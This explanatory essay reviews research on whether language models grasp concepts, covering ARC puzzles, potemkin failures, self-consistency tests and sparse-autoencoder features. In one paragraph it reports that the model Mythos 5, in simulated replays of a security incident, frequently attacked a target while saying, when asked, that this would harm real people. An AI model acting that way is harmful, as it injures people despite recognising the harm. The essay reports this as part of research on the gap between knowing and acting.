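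For some concepts, the problem seems more serious. One group of puzzles asks which of several overlapping shapes is at the bottom of the pile. When the puzzles were given as text, 71% of the models' correct rules for this group were unintended, and few mentioned depth. Claude, for example, identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. The digits in the text version can't fully explain this, since the figure was still 63% with images. Even so, a model that misses the overlap in a grid might reason well about papers piled on a desk, so the results may show a limit on where it can apply the concept.

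People also adopt rules that the designers didn't intend. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied the wrong answers that people gave to the original ARC puzzles. For each wrong answer, a language model edited a program for the right rule, and the researchers kept any edited program that produced exactly that answer. They found programs for about half of the wrong answers. These programs were usually simpler than the right ones. About a fifth of the answers they reproduced came from rules that fitted only some of the examples. The AI models they tested showed similar tendencies in their errors.

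However, fewer than 2% of the human errors they could reproduce came from a rule that fitted every example, while o3 stated such a rule for 52% of its wrong grids in text. The true difference may be smaller, because the studies used different puzzles and editing the right program is unlikely to uncover a rule that is nothing like the intended one. Still, people who go wrong seem usually to have overlooked some of the examples, while o3 more often found an unexpected rule that fitted them all.

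### Newer models and more test grids

Models have improved a lot since then. A pre-release version of o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 at its highest setting, and Chollet's team later produced harder versions of the test. According to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

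A score of 95.8% leaves less room for unintended rules than o3's 76% did. In Beger and colleagues' text results, o3 produced the right grid 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. If unintended rules failed that often on ARC-AGI-2, a model with Astra's score could be using them on at most about a tenth of the puzzles. This estimate is rough because ARC Prize has allowed two attempts at each puzzle, and a stronger model might find unintended rules that fail less often. Someone would have to read and sort the new models' rules to find out.

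An easier test is to change the symbols. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with characters such as "!" and "&" and tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that came between o3 and Astra. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so a solver that relied only on the intended concepts should have done equally well. The researchers suspect that the model had adapted too closely to the digits in training. It might also have more trouble reading rows of punctuation, in which case the lower scores would be weak evidence about its concepts.

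Another way to expose a wrong rule is to use more test grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (*ConceptARC at Scale*, 2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, and made 100 puzzles per concept with ten test grids each. They tested eight openly available reasoning models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one test grid for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. Its scores were highest for concepts that depend on position, such as "center" (83%), and low for "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%).

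Requiring all ten is demanding, since a solver that has the right rule but slips on one grid in twenty would complete all ten only 60% of the time. Many of the failures could therefore be slips. But if Qwen's successes had been spread randomly across the puzzles, it would have completed all ten for only about 1% of them. The actual 23% suggests that it had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial rule, or none, for others. Having only three examples may have made the puzzles harder. A small network that the researchers trained only on these puzzles completed all ten grids for 2% of them when it learned from three examples of each, and for 58% when it learned from 24.

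Mondorf and colleagues also measured the models' internal activity after the last example, when a model has all the information it needs to infer the rule. They calculated how often two puzzles that shared a feature had more similar activity than two that didn't (chance would give 50%). In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the figure was 73% for puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 65% for puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept. Activity for a puzzle about recolouring whatever is inside a box therefore tended to be closer to activity for other recolouring puzzles than for a puzzle about deleting whatever is inside a box.

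The model may still have the concept *inside*. A solver about to produce a grid needs to represent what to do, and people might well sort the puzzles by operation too. The measure also compares overall activity, and a representation of *inside* could be a small part of that. The researchers point out that the finding is a correlation, because they didn't alter the activity to see whether the answers changed.

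### Asking models to state what they have learned

ARC puzzles have one intended rule but allow others. Some researchers have used simpler tasks to test whether a model can state the rule that fits its own behaviour. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) showed models short strings of words labelled by a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They tested each model on new strings, including tricky ones with misspellings or changed capitals, and then asked it for the rule. They counted any rule that matched the model's behaviour as correct, even if it wasn't the one they had used to label the strings.

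On the three kinds of rule that each model handled best, GPT-3 classified 90% of the tricky strings correctly but stated the rule only 7% of the time. GPT-4 classified 93% correctly and stated the rule 72% of the time. The researchers trained GPT-3 until it followed ten kinds of rule reliably, but it did not state the rule in any of 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, it still never stated the rule for seven of the ten kinds.

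These are old models, but a gap also appears in a more controlled study, *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026), which tested four openly available models from 2024 and early 2025. Each example described an item by seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and the correct label depended on at most four of them. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to rule out all but one concept of the permitted kind. So a model that stated a different rule couldn't have found a legitimate alternative, as o3 might have on ConceptARC.

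The models labelled 67% to 83% of new items correctly. When the researchers applied each model's stated rule to the same items, it gave the right label only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The stated rules usually included nearly all the attributes, relevant or not. One explanation is that the models labelled new items by their similarity to the examples and invented a rule when asked for one. If so, their success with new items is weaker evidence that they had the concept.

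Liu and colleagues then trained a smaller model. When they trained it only to state rules, it stated the right one 96% of the time, but its labelling of new items fell to chance. When they trained it on both tasks, it reached 97% or more on both. So a model can have one skill without the other, at least after narrow training of this sort. The two tend to go together in other settings, such as the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), where how well models stated a game's rules correlated with how efficiently they played it (0.54, compared with 0.85 in people).

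These studies gave the models labelled examples or a game to learn from. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) instead asked models and people to state how much of a drawing must be coloured red before they would call the object red. They also showed both groups partly coloured drawings and asked what colour each object was. GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had its usual colour. In one case the model set the threshold at 50%, described an apple as predominantly white and still answered "red".

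The researchers say that people kept to their rules, even though the threshold people stated was higher than the one they used. They put it at 52% to 60% on average, depending on when they were asked, but switched at around 26% to 33%. The proposed explanation is that people overestimate how much of a drawing is coloured, so they believed they were following their rule. This explanation doesn't apply to the models, which estimated the coloured area accurately.

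The task is hardest when a model must state a rule it learned in training, with no examples in view. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and very little about its price. The researchers picked these preferences at random, so the models couldn't guess them from common sense, and never stated them in the training data. They then asked the models, in separate conversations, to say how much weight they had given each attribute.

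A version of Qwen3-32B learned to choose well before it learned to report its preferences accurately. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. With three times as much training, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose almost as well but never learned to report accurately. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to train directly for accurate reporting, using an add-on that learns to describe the behaviour of many specially trained models.

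Atkinson and colleagues also estimated which trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two sets of weights were more similar in models that reported accurately (an average of 0.34, against 0.08 in the others), which suggests that accurate reports depended on the same stored preferences as the choices. This is better evidence than a match between a model's stated rule and its answer, because it concerns how the model produced both. But similarity varied so much within each group that a low score wouldn't show that a particular model's report was wrong.

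## Models that define a concept correctly but misapply it

A model can also state the right rule and then misapply it, as GPT-4o did with its ABAB stanza. Mancoridis and colleagues call such failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. They argue that if models produce potemkins, passing an exam designed for people is poor evidence that a model has a concept.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

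The argument starts with the set X of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each string the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that a person might have, so it contains f\* and every human misunderstanding of the concept. A keystone is a minimal set of strings S such that:

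if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Suppose that people interpret "haiku" in only three ways. Some know that the lines have five, seven and five syllables, some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others accept any poem with three lines. A 5-8-5 poem about rain is then a keystone on its own, because only someone with the correct interpretation will reject it. If a student rejects it, a teacher can conclude that the student would also classify every other poem correctly.

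Let F_l be the set of interpretations a language model might have. Suppose one of them accepts 5-7-5 poems and any poem that mentions a frog. A model with this interpretation correctly rejects the poem about rain but classifies a limerick about a frog as a haiku. It has passed the keystone with the wrong interpretation, so the limerick is a potemkin.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models and people can misunderstand a concept in the same ways. Keystones would also be valid under a slightly weaker condition, where models can misunderstand the concept only in ways that people can.

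The reasoning is valid, but F_h is small only if we ignore slips. People who know the 5-7-5 rule sometimes miscount syllables. If every wrong answer were part of someone's interpretation, a person who miscounted one poem in fifty wouldn't have f\*, and there would be about as many human interpretations as ways to miscount. The framework sensibly leaves such slips out of F_h, but when the researchers test models, they count every wrong answer as a potemkin. A model may also answer the same question differently on different runs, in which case no single function describes it. A fair comparison would separate a model's slips from its misunderstandings, as we do for people.

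### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, mostly from 2024, defined each one, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. The models also had to use the concepts in three ways:

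- **Classifying:** saying whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
- **Generating:** writing a new instance under constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

When a model had defined a concept correctly, its average failure rate was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first figure is not the share of wrong answers. Someone who guesses gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to give guessing a score of 1:

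rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy), so accuracy = 1 − 0.55/2 = 72.5%.

They doubled only the error rate for classifying, so the models generated and edited correctly 60% of the time. The models therefore made fewer errors in classifying (27.5%) than in the other tasks (40%), although the published rate for classifying is higher, at 55%. The doubling is defensible, since 72.5% correct is less impressive when guessing gives 50%, but it is easy to misread. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three rates to undo the scaling, so its error rates for generating and editing are about 20%, half the real figure.

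The results also differ a lot between subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated examples of psychological biases but classified only 69% of examples correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time they tried to generate an example from game theory. Each of these generation results is based on at most eleven answers per model, so the exact figures are unreliable.

Some of the game theory tasks were also hard for reasons that have little to do with the concept. For a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which players choose their actions at random and neither gains by changing the odds, a model had to construct a table of payoffs that made one player choose the first action with a specified probability. A model could get the algebra for this wrong even if it had the concept of an equilibrium. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models trained to reason at length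 before answering, classified 91% of the game theory examples correctly, more than any other model, but failed on 63% of the examples it had to generate.

The psychological biases raise a different problem, because people can agree on what a bias is and still disagree about whether someone shows it. The test used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and took the majority view of three psychologists as the correct label. In one post, a 19-year-old man says that his girlfriend guards her phone and never talks about herself, and worries that he isn't good enough for her. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people have selfish motives. The models matched the labels only 59% to 69% of the time, but some of the mismatches may reflect a different reading of the post or a different conception of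 the bias.

### Whether people would do better

Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people who define a concept correctly go on to misapply it. The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. This is quite plausible for Nash equilibrium and less so for haiku. If it is common, a correct definition doesn't reliably show understanding even in people, and misapplying a concept after defining it doesn't distinguish models from people. The post still expresses doubt that people would fail as often as the models did.

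The researchers accept that one correct definition may not be enough, just as we might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before trusting that they understand it. They simulated longer keystones, each with a correct definition and several correct classifications, and checked whether a model that passed one also answered all ten further questions correctly. Longer keystones helped only modestly. But ten out of ten is a high standard, because someone who is right 90% of the time will meet it only 35% of the time.

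Giving the same tasks to people would be more informative. Researchers could select game theory students who define an equilibrium correctly and ask them to construct the same payoff tables. If the students also failed 60% of the time, the models' failures would mainly be evidence that the task is hard. Even without this comparison, the benchmark shows that a correct definition was a poor guide to how well these models would use a concept. That matters to anyone who relies on exam scores, but it doesn't show that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't.

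### Asking models to judge their own examples

A model might misapply a concept because it has a stable but mistaken interpretation, like someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or because it has no stable interpretation at all. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five instances and five non-instances of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether each example was an instance. They called mismatches between the model's answer and its original label incoherence.

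The average incoherence score was 0.22. This score is doubled too, so the models gave inconsistent answers in 11% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no better than chance on game theory. But the rate was less than 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini and about 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, so incoherence as high as GPT-4o's doesn't seem to be a fixed feature of language models.

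A model that consistently applied the 5-8-5 rule would score zero, so a low score doesn't show that a model is right. A high score also leaves unclear whether the model failed in generation or verification, a distinction *The Future of Facts* (2026) draws for factual questions. In a generation failure, a model outputs that the capital of France is London. In a verification failure, it classifies that statement as true when someone else makes it, or classifies the true statement about Paris as false. Telling these failures apart requires an independent source of correct answers, which the incoherence test was designed not to need.

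The researchers also built a fully automated test from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. It also had to write versions of those answers with a subtle error and grade them. The grades differed from the expected ones in 31% of cases, which the researchers doubled to get a rate of 0.62.

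Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. If a model gives an answer as correct and then rejects it when grading, either the answer or the grade is wrong. If it gives a wrong answer and then accepts it, the test misses the mistake, so the true number of mistakes can be higher than the test finds, but not lower.

If the questions have clear answers, this argument works for the number of cases containing at least one mistake, but not for the rate at which a model misapplies a concept. Each case gives the model at least two chances to go wrong, so a model that got 19% of its answers wrong and, independently, 19% of its grades wrong would disagree with itself about 31% of the time. Some of the mistakes also have little to do with the concept being tested. For example, if a model tries to insert a subtle error, fails, and then rightly grades the answer as correct,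 the test counts this as a potemkin.

A mismatch between how a model defines a concept and how it applies it can mean little, as the paper's own example shows. A model correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, where one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. When it graded this answer, it marked it wrong. But the answer was right, because the brothers' parents are the two people's great-great-grandparents. Many people who know what a second cousin is would make the same grading mistake, because it is easy to lose count of the generations.

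The two automated measures also rank the models very differently. o3-mini had the lowest incoherence but a potemkin rate of 0.66, above the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-highest incoherence and the lowest potemkin rate, 0.36. If both measured how coherent a model's concepts are, we would expect their rankings to be more similar.

### Consistency without correctness

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* takes this approach further, with 10 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 491 concepts. In each of 3,951 cases, a model tried to produce something with a certain property, then judged whether it had succeeded. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answer the rewritten question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on this test and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored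 0.71. The models did much better, averaging 0.89, when they had to write a valid example of a concept and then recognise it. A model's consistency therefore depends heavily on the task.

Some researchers measure consistency by comparing the probability that a model produces an answer with the probability that it accepts that answer. These can differ even when the model has made no mistake. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) uses the example of naming a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. A good model should accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", but will usually produce the more common phrase. Tests avoid this problem if they ask a model to judge a specific answer it has already given.

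To test whether more self-consistent models are more reliable, the researchers measured how often each of the ten models repeated a set of doctor-confirmed mistakes that language models had made on realistic medical cases. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for scores on a standard medical exam. In the researchers' statistical model, an increase in consistency from 0.5 to 0.8 goes with an increase in the chance of repeating a mistake from, for example, 30% to about 37%.

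A model can apply a mistaken concept consistently, so consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. It would be more surprising if more consistent models made more mistakes, and the evidence for this is fairly weak. It comes from a comparison of only ten models (p = 0.036), and within a single model, the concepts applied more consistently were not reliably more prone to mistakes (p = 0.66).

The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out one test, which checks whether a model will endorse an answer it has supported with incomplete reasoning. A common mistake in the medical triage cases was to give roughly the right advice but omit a warning or follow-up step. A model that is lenient about incomplete answers might therefore score as both consistent and prone to mistakes. The researchers say more work is needed to separate self-consistency from a general tendency to say yes.

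### Five uses of one rule

Definitions of haiku and the sunk cost fallacy are common in training text, so a model could recite them. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, used ARC puzzles instead, where a model has to work out each rule from a few pairs of grids. For each of 400 public puzzles, they tested whether five newer models could use the rule in five ways:

1. write a program that carries it out, which served as the definition;
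2. say which of five new pairs of grids follow it, getting all five right;
3. make up a new pair that follows it;
4. repair a pair that breaks it; and
5. work backwards from an output grid to an input that would produce it.

The table compares each model's score on the standard test, where it only has to produce the output grid, with the percentage of puzzles for which it succeeded at all five uses. The last column shows what that percentage would be if the model's failures at the five uses were unrelated.

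| Model | Standard test | All five uses | Drop in points | If failures were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 30.9 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 50.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 37.6 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 52.3 | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The drops range from 25 to 52 points, and they change how the models rank. Kimi did worst on the standard test but about as well as Claude on all five uses. The models had probably seen the public puzzles in training, so the researchers also wrote 50 new ones. On these, the models scored 17% to 64% on the standard test and 1% to 8% on all five uses. Again, there is no proper human baseline. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it, and they didn't test people on the five uses.

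Much of the drop comes from requiring a pass on every test. Someone who passes each of five tests 85% of the time, failing at random, will pass all five only 44% of the time. The models did better than predicted in the last column, mainly because a puzzle that is hard in one form tends to be hard in the others.

Beger and colleagues tested whether varied questions reveal failures that repeated ones miss, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests. Testing each of the five uses once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing a single use five times did so in 20.2%. Varying the questions helped, but repeating the same kind would have exposed most of the failures anyway. GPT-5.4 also passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one full run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. If it had simply lacked the rules for the puzzles it failed,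 the two sets should have overlapped much more.

### What the 21.1% agreement figure shows

Beger and colleagues also checked whether models contradict their own definitions by comparing each correct program with the same model's answers in three of the other uses. The programs were consistent with 99.1% of the models' right answers but only 21.1% of their wrong ones. They conclude that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly.

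But this low figure follows almost automatically from how they selected the cases. Suppose a program gives the right answer for every grid, and the model wrongly classifies a certain pair as following the rule. The program will classify that pair as not following it. With perfect programs, agreement on such wrong answers would be 0%, whatever caused the errors.

The 21.1% figure is above zero largely because the researchers counted a program as correct if it handled the puzzle's own few examples, and some of these programs fail on other grids. A program can also agree with an answer the researchers marked wrong for another reason, such as copying an example. So the figure mostly measures how imperfect the "correct" definitions were.

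From the paper's counts, we can work out how often wrong answers follow a correct definition, which is more informative. On the public puzzles, after writing a correct program, the models misjudged 1,061 of 14,730 pairs (7%). They failed 472 of 2,948 times when making up a new pair (16%) and 299 of 2,948 times when working backwards (10%). If we include the puzzles for which they wrote a wrong program, the last two rates rise to about 24% and 15%. A correct definition is therefore some evidence that a model can use the rule, but it doesn't guarantee it. On the new puzzles, the error rates after a correct program were higher, at 19%, 40% and 30%, though they are based on only 128 correct programs.

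Even these errors may not be contradictions in the usual sense, because the researchers tested each use in a new conversation and the model had to work out the rule from the examples each time. It may have found the right rule when writing the program and a different one when making up a pair. The models tested on ConceptARC often changed their stated rule between attempts. A tester could check for this by showing the model its own program and asking for a pair that follows it. If the model still failed, the problem would be in applying the rule, since the model would no longer have to find it.

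### Lacking a concept, slipping and not acting on it

A wrong answer after a correct definition is evidence against a model's having the concept only if it comes from a misunderstanding. The clearest sign of a misunderstanding is a pattern of errors. Suppose a model recites the 5-7-5 rule but accepts every poem about a frog as a haiku, makes the same mistake on every run, and defends it even with its own definition in view. That model is more like a student who has memorised an answer. We might say that it lacks the concept, or that it has a related concept that usually gives the same results.

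Slips vary from one attempt to the next, and they become rarer when a model can reason for longer. When Beger and colleagues turned off Claude's extended reasoning, the share of puzzles on which it succeeded at all five uses fell from 38% to 22%. Claude presumably had the same concepts in both conditions, just as a person still has the concept of division without a pencil. A model may also recognise a slip when it checks its work. Slips matter as much as misunderstandings to a user who needs correct answers, but a second attempt or more time will often fix a slip.

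A model can also apply a concept correctly and then fail to act on the result. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it moved around a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose to move that way. They asked for the report separately from the move, so the model may not have considered the wall when it chose. Three illustrations also don't show how common this is.

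Okcu and colleagues tried to measure the gap more generally. Over 3,194 decisions, they estimated what the model believed about its position and how much it valued each place it could move to. By this measure, the model's moves fitted its beliefs and values better after it had reasoned than when it had to move immediately. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

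The same gap can appear with the concept of harm. In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute that the AI model Mythos 5 frequently attacked a target in simulated replays, even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*). Teaching such a model a better definition of harm probably wouldn't help much, since it can already judge correctly when asked.

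A model can have the concept of harm without being moved by harm. A person who knows exactly what a punch will do and throws it anyway has the concept, and if having it required acting on it, nobody could harm anyone knowingly. Brandom's two-year-old, who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't run, lacks the concept of fire because the child doesn't know what follows from a fire, such as that the toys will burn.

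## Internal representations as evidence of a concept

gpt-oss-20b's reports about blocked directions didn't show whether it took the walls into account when it moved. Researchers can sometimes settle such questions by recording and altering a model's internal activity, which is also where anyone who thinks concepts are representations would look for them.

### How researchers find features

A layer's numbers for a token are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. The further the point lies along a feature's direction, the more active the feature is. Models seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works because only a few features are relevant at once. For example, a text about the Eiffel Tower rarely involves quantum physics. Superposition also means that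 a single number usually has no clear meaning.

To separate the overlapping directions, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on records of the first network's activity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of that year. Their autoencoders approximate the activity *x* as a sum of directions *d*, each with a strength *f* of zero or more:

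x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here *b* is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million directions, but on average fewer than 300 were active on each token. To name a feature, the researchers read the texts on which it was most active. The approximation accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity, so it may have missed up to 35%.

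To probe a model for a concept, a researcher chooses a property, collects examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart using only the model's activity. A linear probe calculates *w · x + b*, where *x* is the activity represented as a list of numbers and the weights *w* and constant *b* are learned. It classifies an example as having the property if the result is positive. If the positive examples all mention politicians and the others mention no people, the probe may learn *person* instead of *politician*. The result also depends on which property the researcher chooses. Beckmann and Queloz describe how linear probes for black and white pieces did badly on Othello-GPT, the network trained on game records, while probes for "mine" and "yours" were almost perfect.

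Neither method shows that the model uses what the researcher has found. A climate simulation contains jet streams that a classifier could detect, but nobody would say the program understands jet streams. The clusters of similar activity for ConceptARC puzzles raise the same doubt. Researchers therefore also intervene by steering, which changes a feature's strength, or ablation, which sets it to zero.

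### Testing the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Beckmann and Queloz discuss what a feature needs before we can compare it to a human concept of some thing X. Their discussion yields five conditions:

1. The feature responds to X in many guises.
2. It responds to little else.
3. Changing its strength changes the model's behaviour in ways related to X.
4. The model relies on it to succeed at tasks involving X.
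5. It has the function of representing X, so activating it for something else is an error.

Their main example is the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024. It was the most active feature when the model read the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in each of several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives no rigorous measure of how often the feature fails to respond to a reference to the bridge, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of references.

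To check whether the feature responds to much else, the researchers had another model rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations nearly always matched the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, objects that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active, so the feature's name gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues think weak activations matter less because the strongest ones affect behaviour most. One suggestion in the post's comments is to ignore activity below about half the maximum. This would make the name more accurate, but weak activity might still affect the output in combination with other features.

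When steering fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a steered version, announced in *Golden Gate Claude*. Conversations on any topic drifted back to the bridge. But the feature never reaches that strength in ordinary use. Pressing on your eyeball makes you see patches of light, but tells you little about how you normally see. A defender of the steering evidence can reply that random interference would be more likely to produce nonsense than fluent talk about the right bridge. The steering result is therefore good evidence of how the rest of the network responds to this direction, but weaker evidence of what the feature does at normal strengths.

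Beckmann and Queloz also take the steering result to show that the model uses the feature to produce its output. The result seems insufficient to show this, because a feature that played no part in answering questions about the bridge could still disrupt the output when set to ten times its maximum. A better test would be to remove the feature and then ask the model what the orange bridge in San Francisco is called.

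Templeton and colleagues have better evidence of this kind for other features. They gave the model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set each active feature to zero, one at a time. Removing the features for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers did the most to make "Sacramento" less likely relative to "Albany". When the question was about his team's biggest rival, removing the California feature made little difference. Removing a feature doesn't push any feature above its normal strength, so this method largely avoids the worry about steering. The California feature was only the 97th most active in the first sentence, so a feature's activity can be a poor guide to its effect on the answer. The researchers say the example is somewhat cherry-picked and that the method was less revealing for some other prompts.

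The remaining condition is that the feature can be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the view that training gives internal states their functions. On this view, a feature shaped to track the bridge makes an error when it responds strongly to a different bridge. But it is hard to say which activations are errors. If the feature responds weakly to Alcatraz, it may be misfiring, or its function may be to track San Francisco landmarks, with the bridge as the central example. Reading more of the texts that activate it won't settle this, because both descriptions fit them. Researchers would need to find out which activations help the model predict text, since training would have favoured those.

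Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that representations should be arranged like the things they represent and should support familiar patterns of reasoning. The bridge feature meets the first condition fairly well. The directions closest to it include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act.

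Later work has partly confirmed the 2024 result. Beckmann and Queloz cite a feature for eyes, reported in 2025, that responds to descriptions in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes. They also cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders can yield interpretable features even from networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing, so a feature that only responds to something recognisable is weak evidence of a concept. This makes evidence from interventions more important.

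### Whether a concept has to be a single feature

The number of features researchers find depends partly on their tools. Templeton and colleagues applied three autoencoders of different sizes to the same model. The smallest, with about a million features, had one feature for San Francisco. The next had two in the corresponding region, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Features can also group things that people would separate. One feature responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly to instructions about which holes to put parts through. Another responded to misspelled variable names and division by zero in code, but not to spelling mistakes in English.

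Failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Rarely mentioned things were less likely to have their own feature. The model may still represent something that lacks its own feature by combining others, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

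Even the Golden Gate Bridge involves more than one feature. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were those for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the names of landmarks. Some of these features are about words, and others are about what the words stand for.

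If concepts are representations, they have to be reusable parts of thoughts, but a concept doesn't have to be a single direction in one layer. A group of features could be such a part if the model used them together across many contexts. We need some restriction on which groups count, because a researcher with millions of features to choose from can probably find a combination that fits any set of examples. It seems reasonable to apply the same five conditions to the group. For instance, removing all eleven San Francisco features should impair the model's answers about the city generally, but not its answers about Chicago. For someone who thinks concepts are abilities, it doesn't matter how many features an ability depends on.

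### From features to facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to mean grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers of it. The lowest is conceptual understanding, in which a model has a feature that connects the different appearances of one thing. The next is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a model connects features to represent facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. The highest is principled understanding, in which a model replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact mechanism, or circuit, that generates them.

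Their best example of a principle is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers that wrap round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12. In this system, 55 + 71 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on other sums. After around 10,000 passes through those examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number *a* as an angle, 2πka/113, and to add angles using rules such as:

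cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

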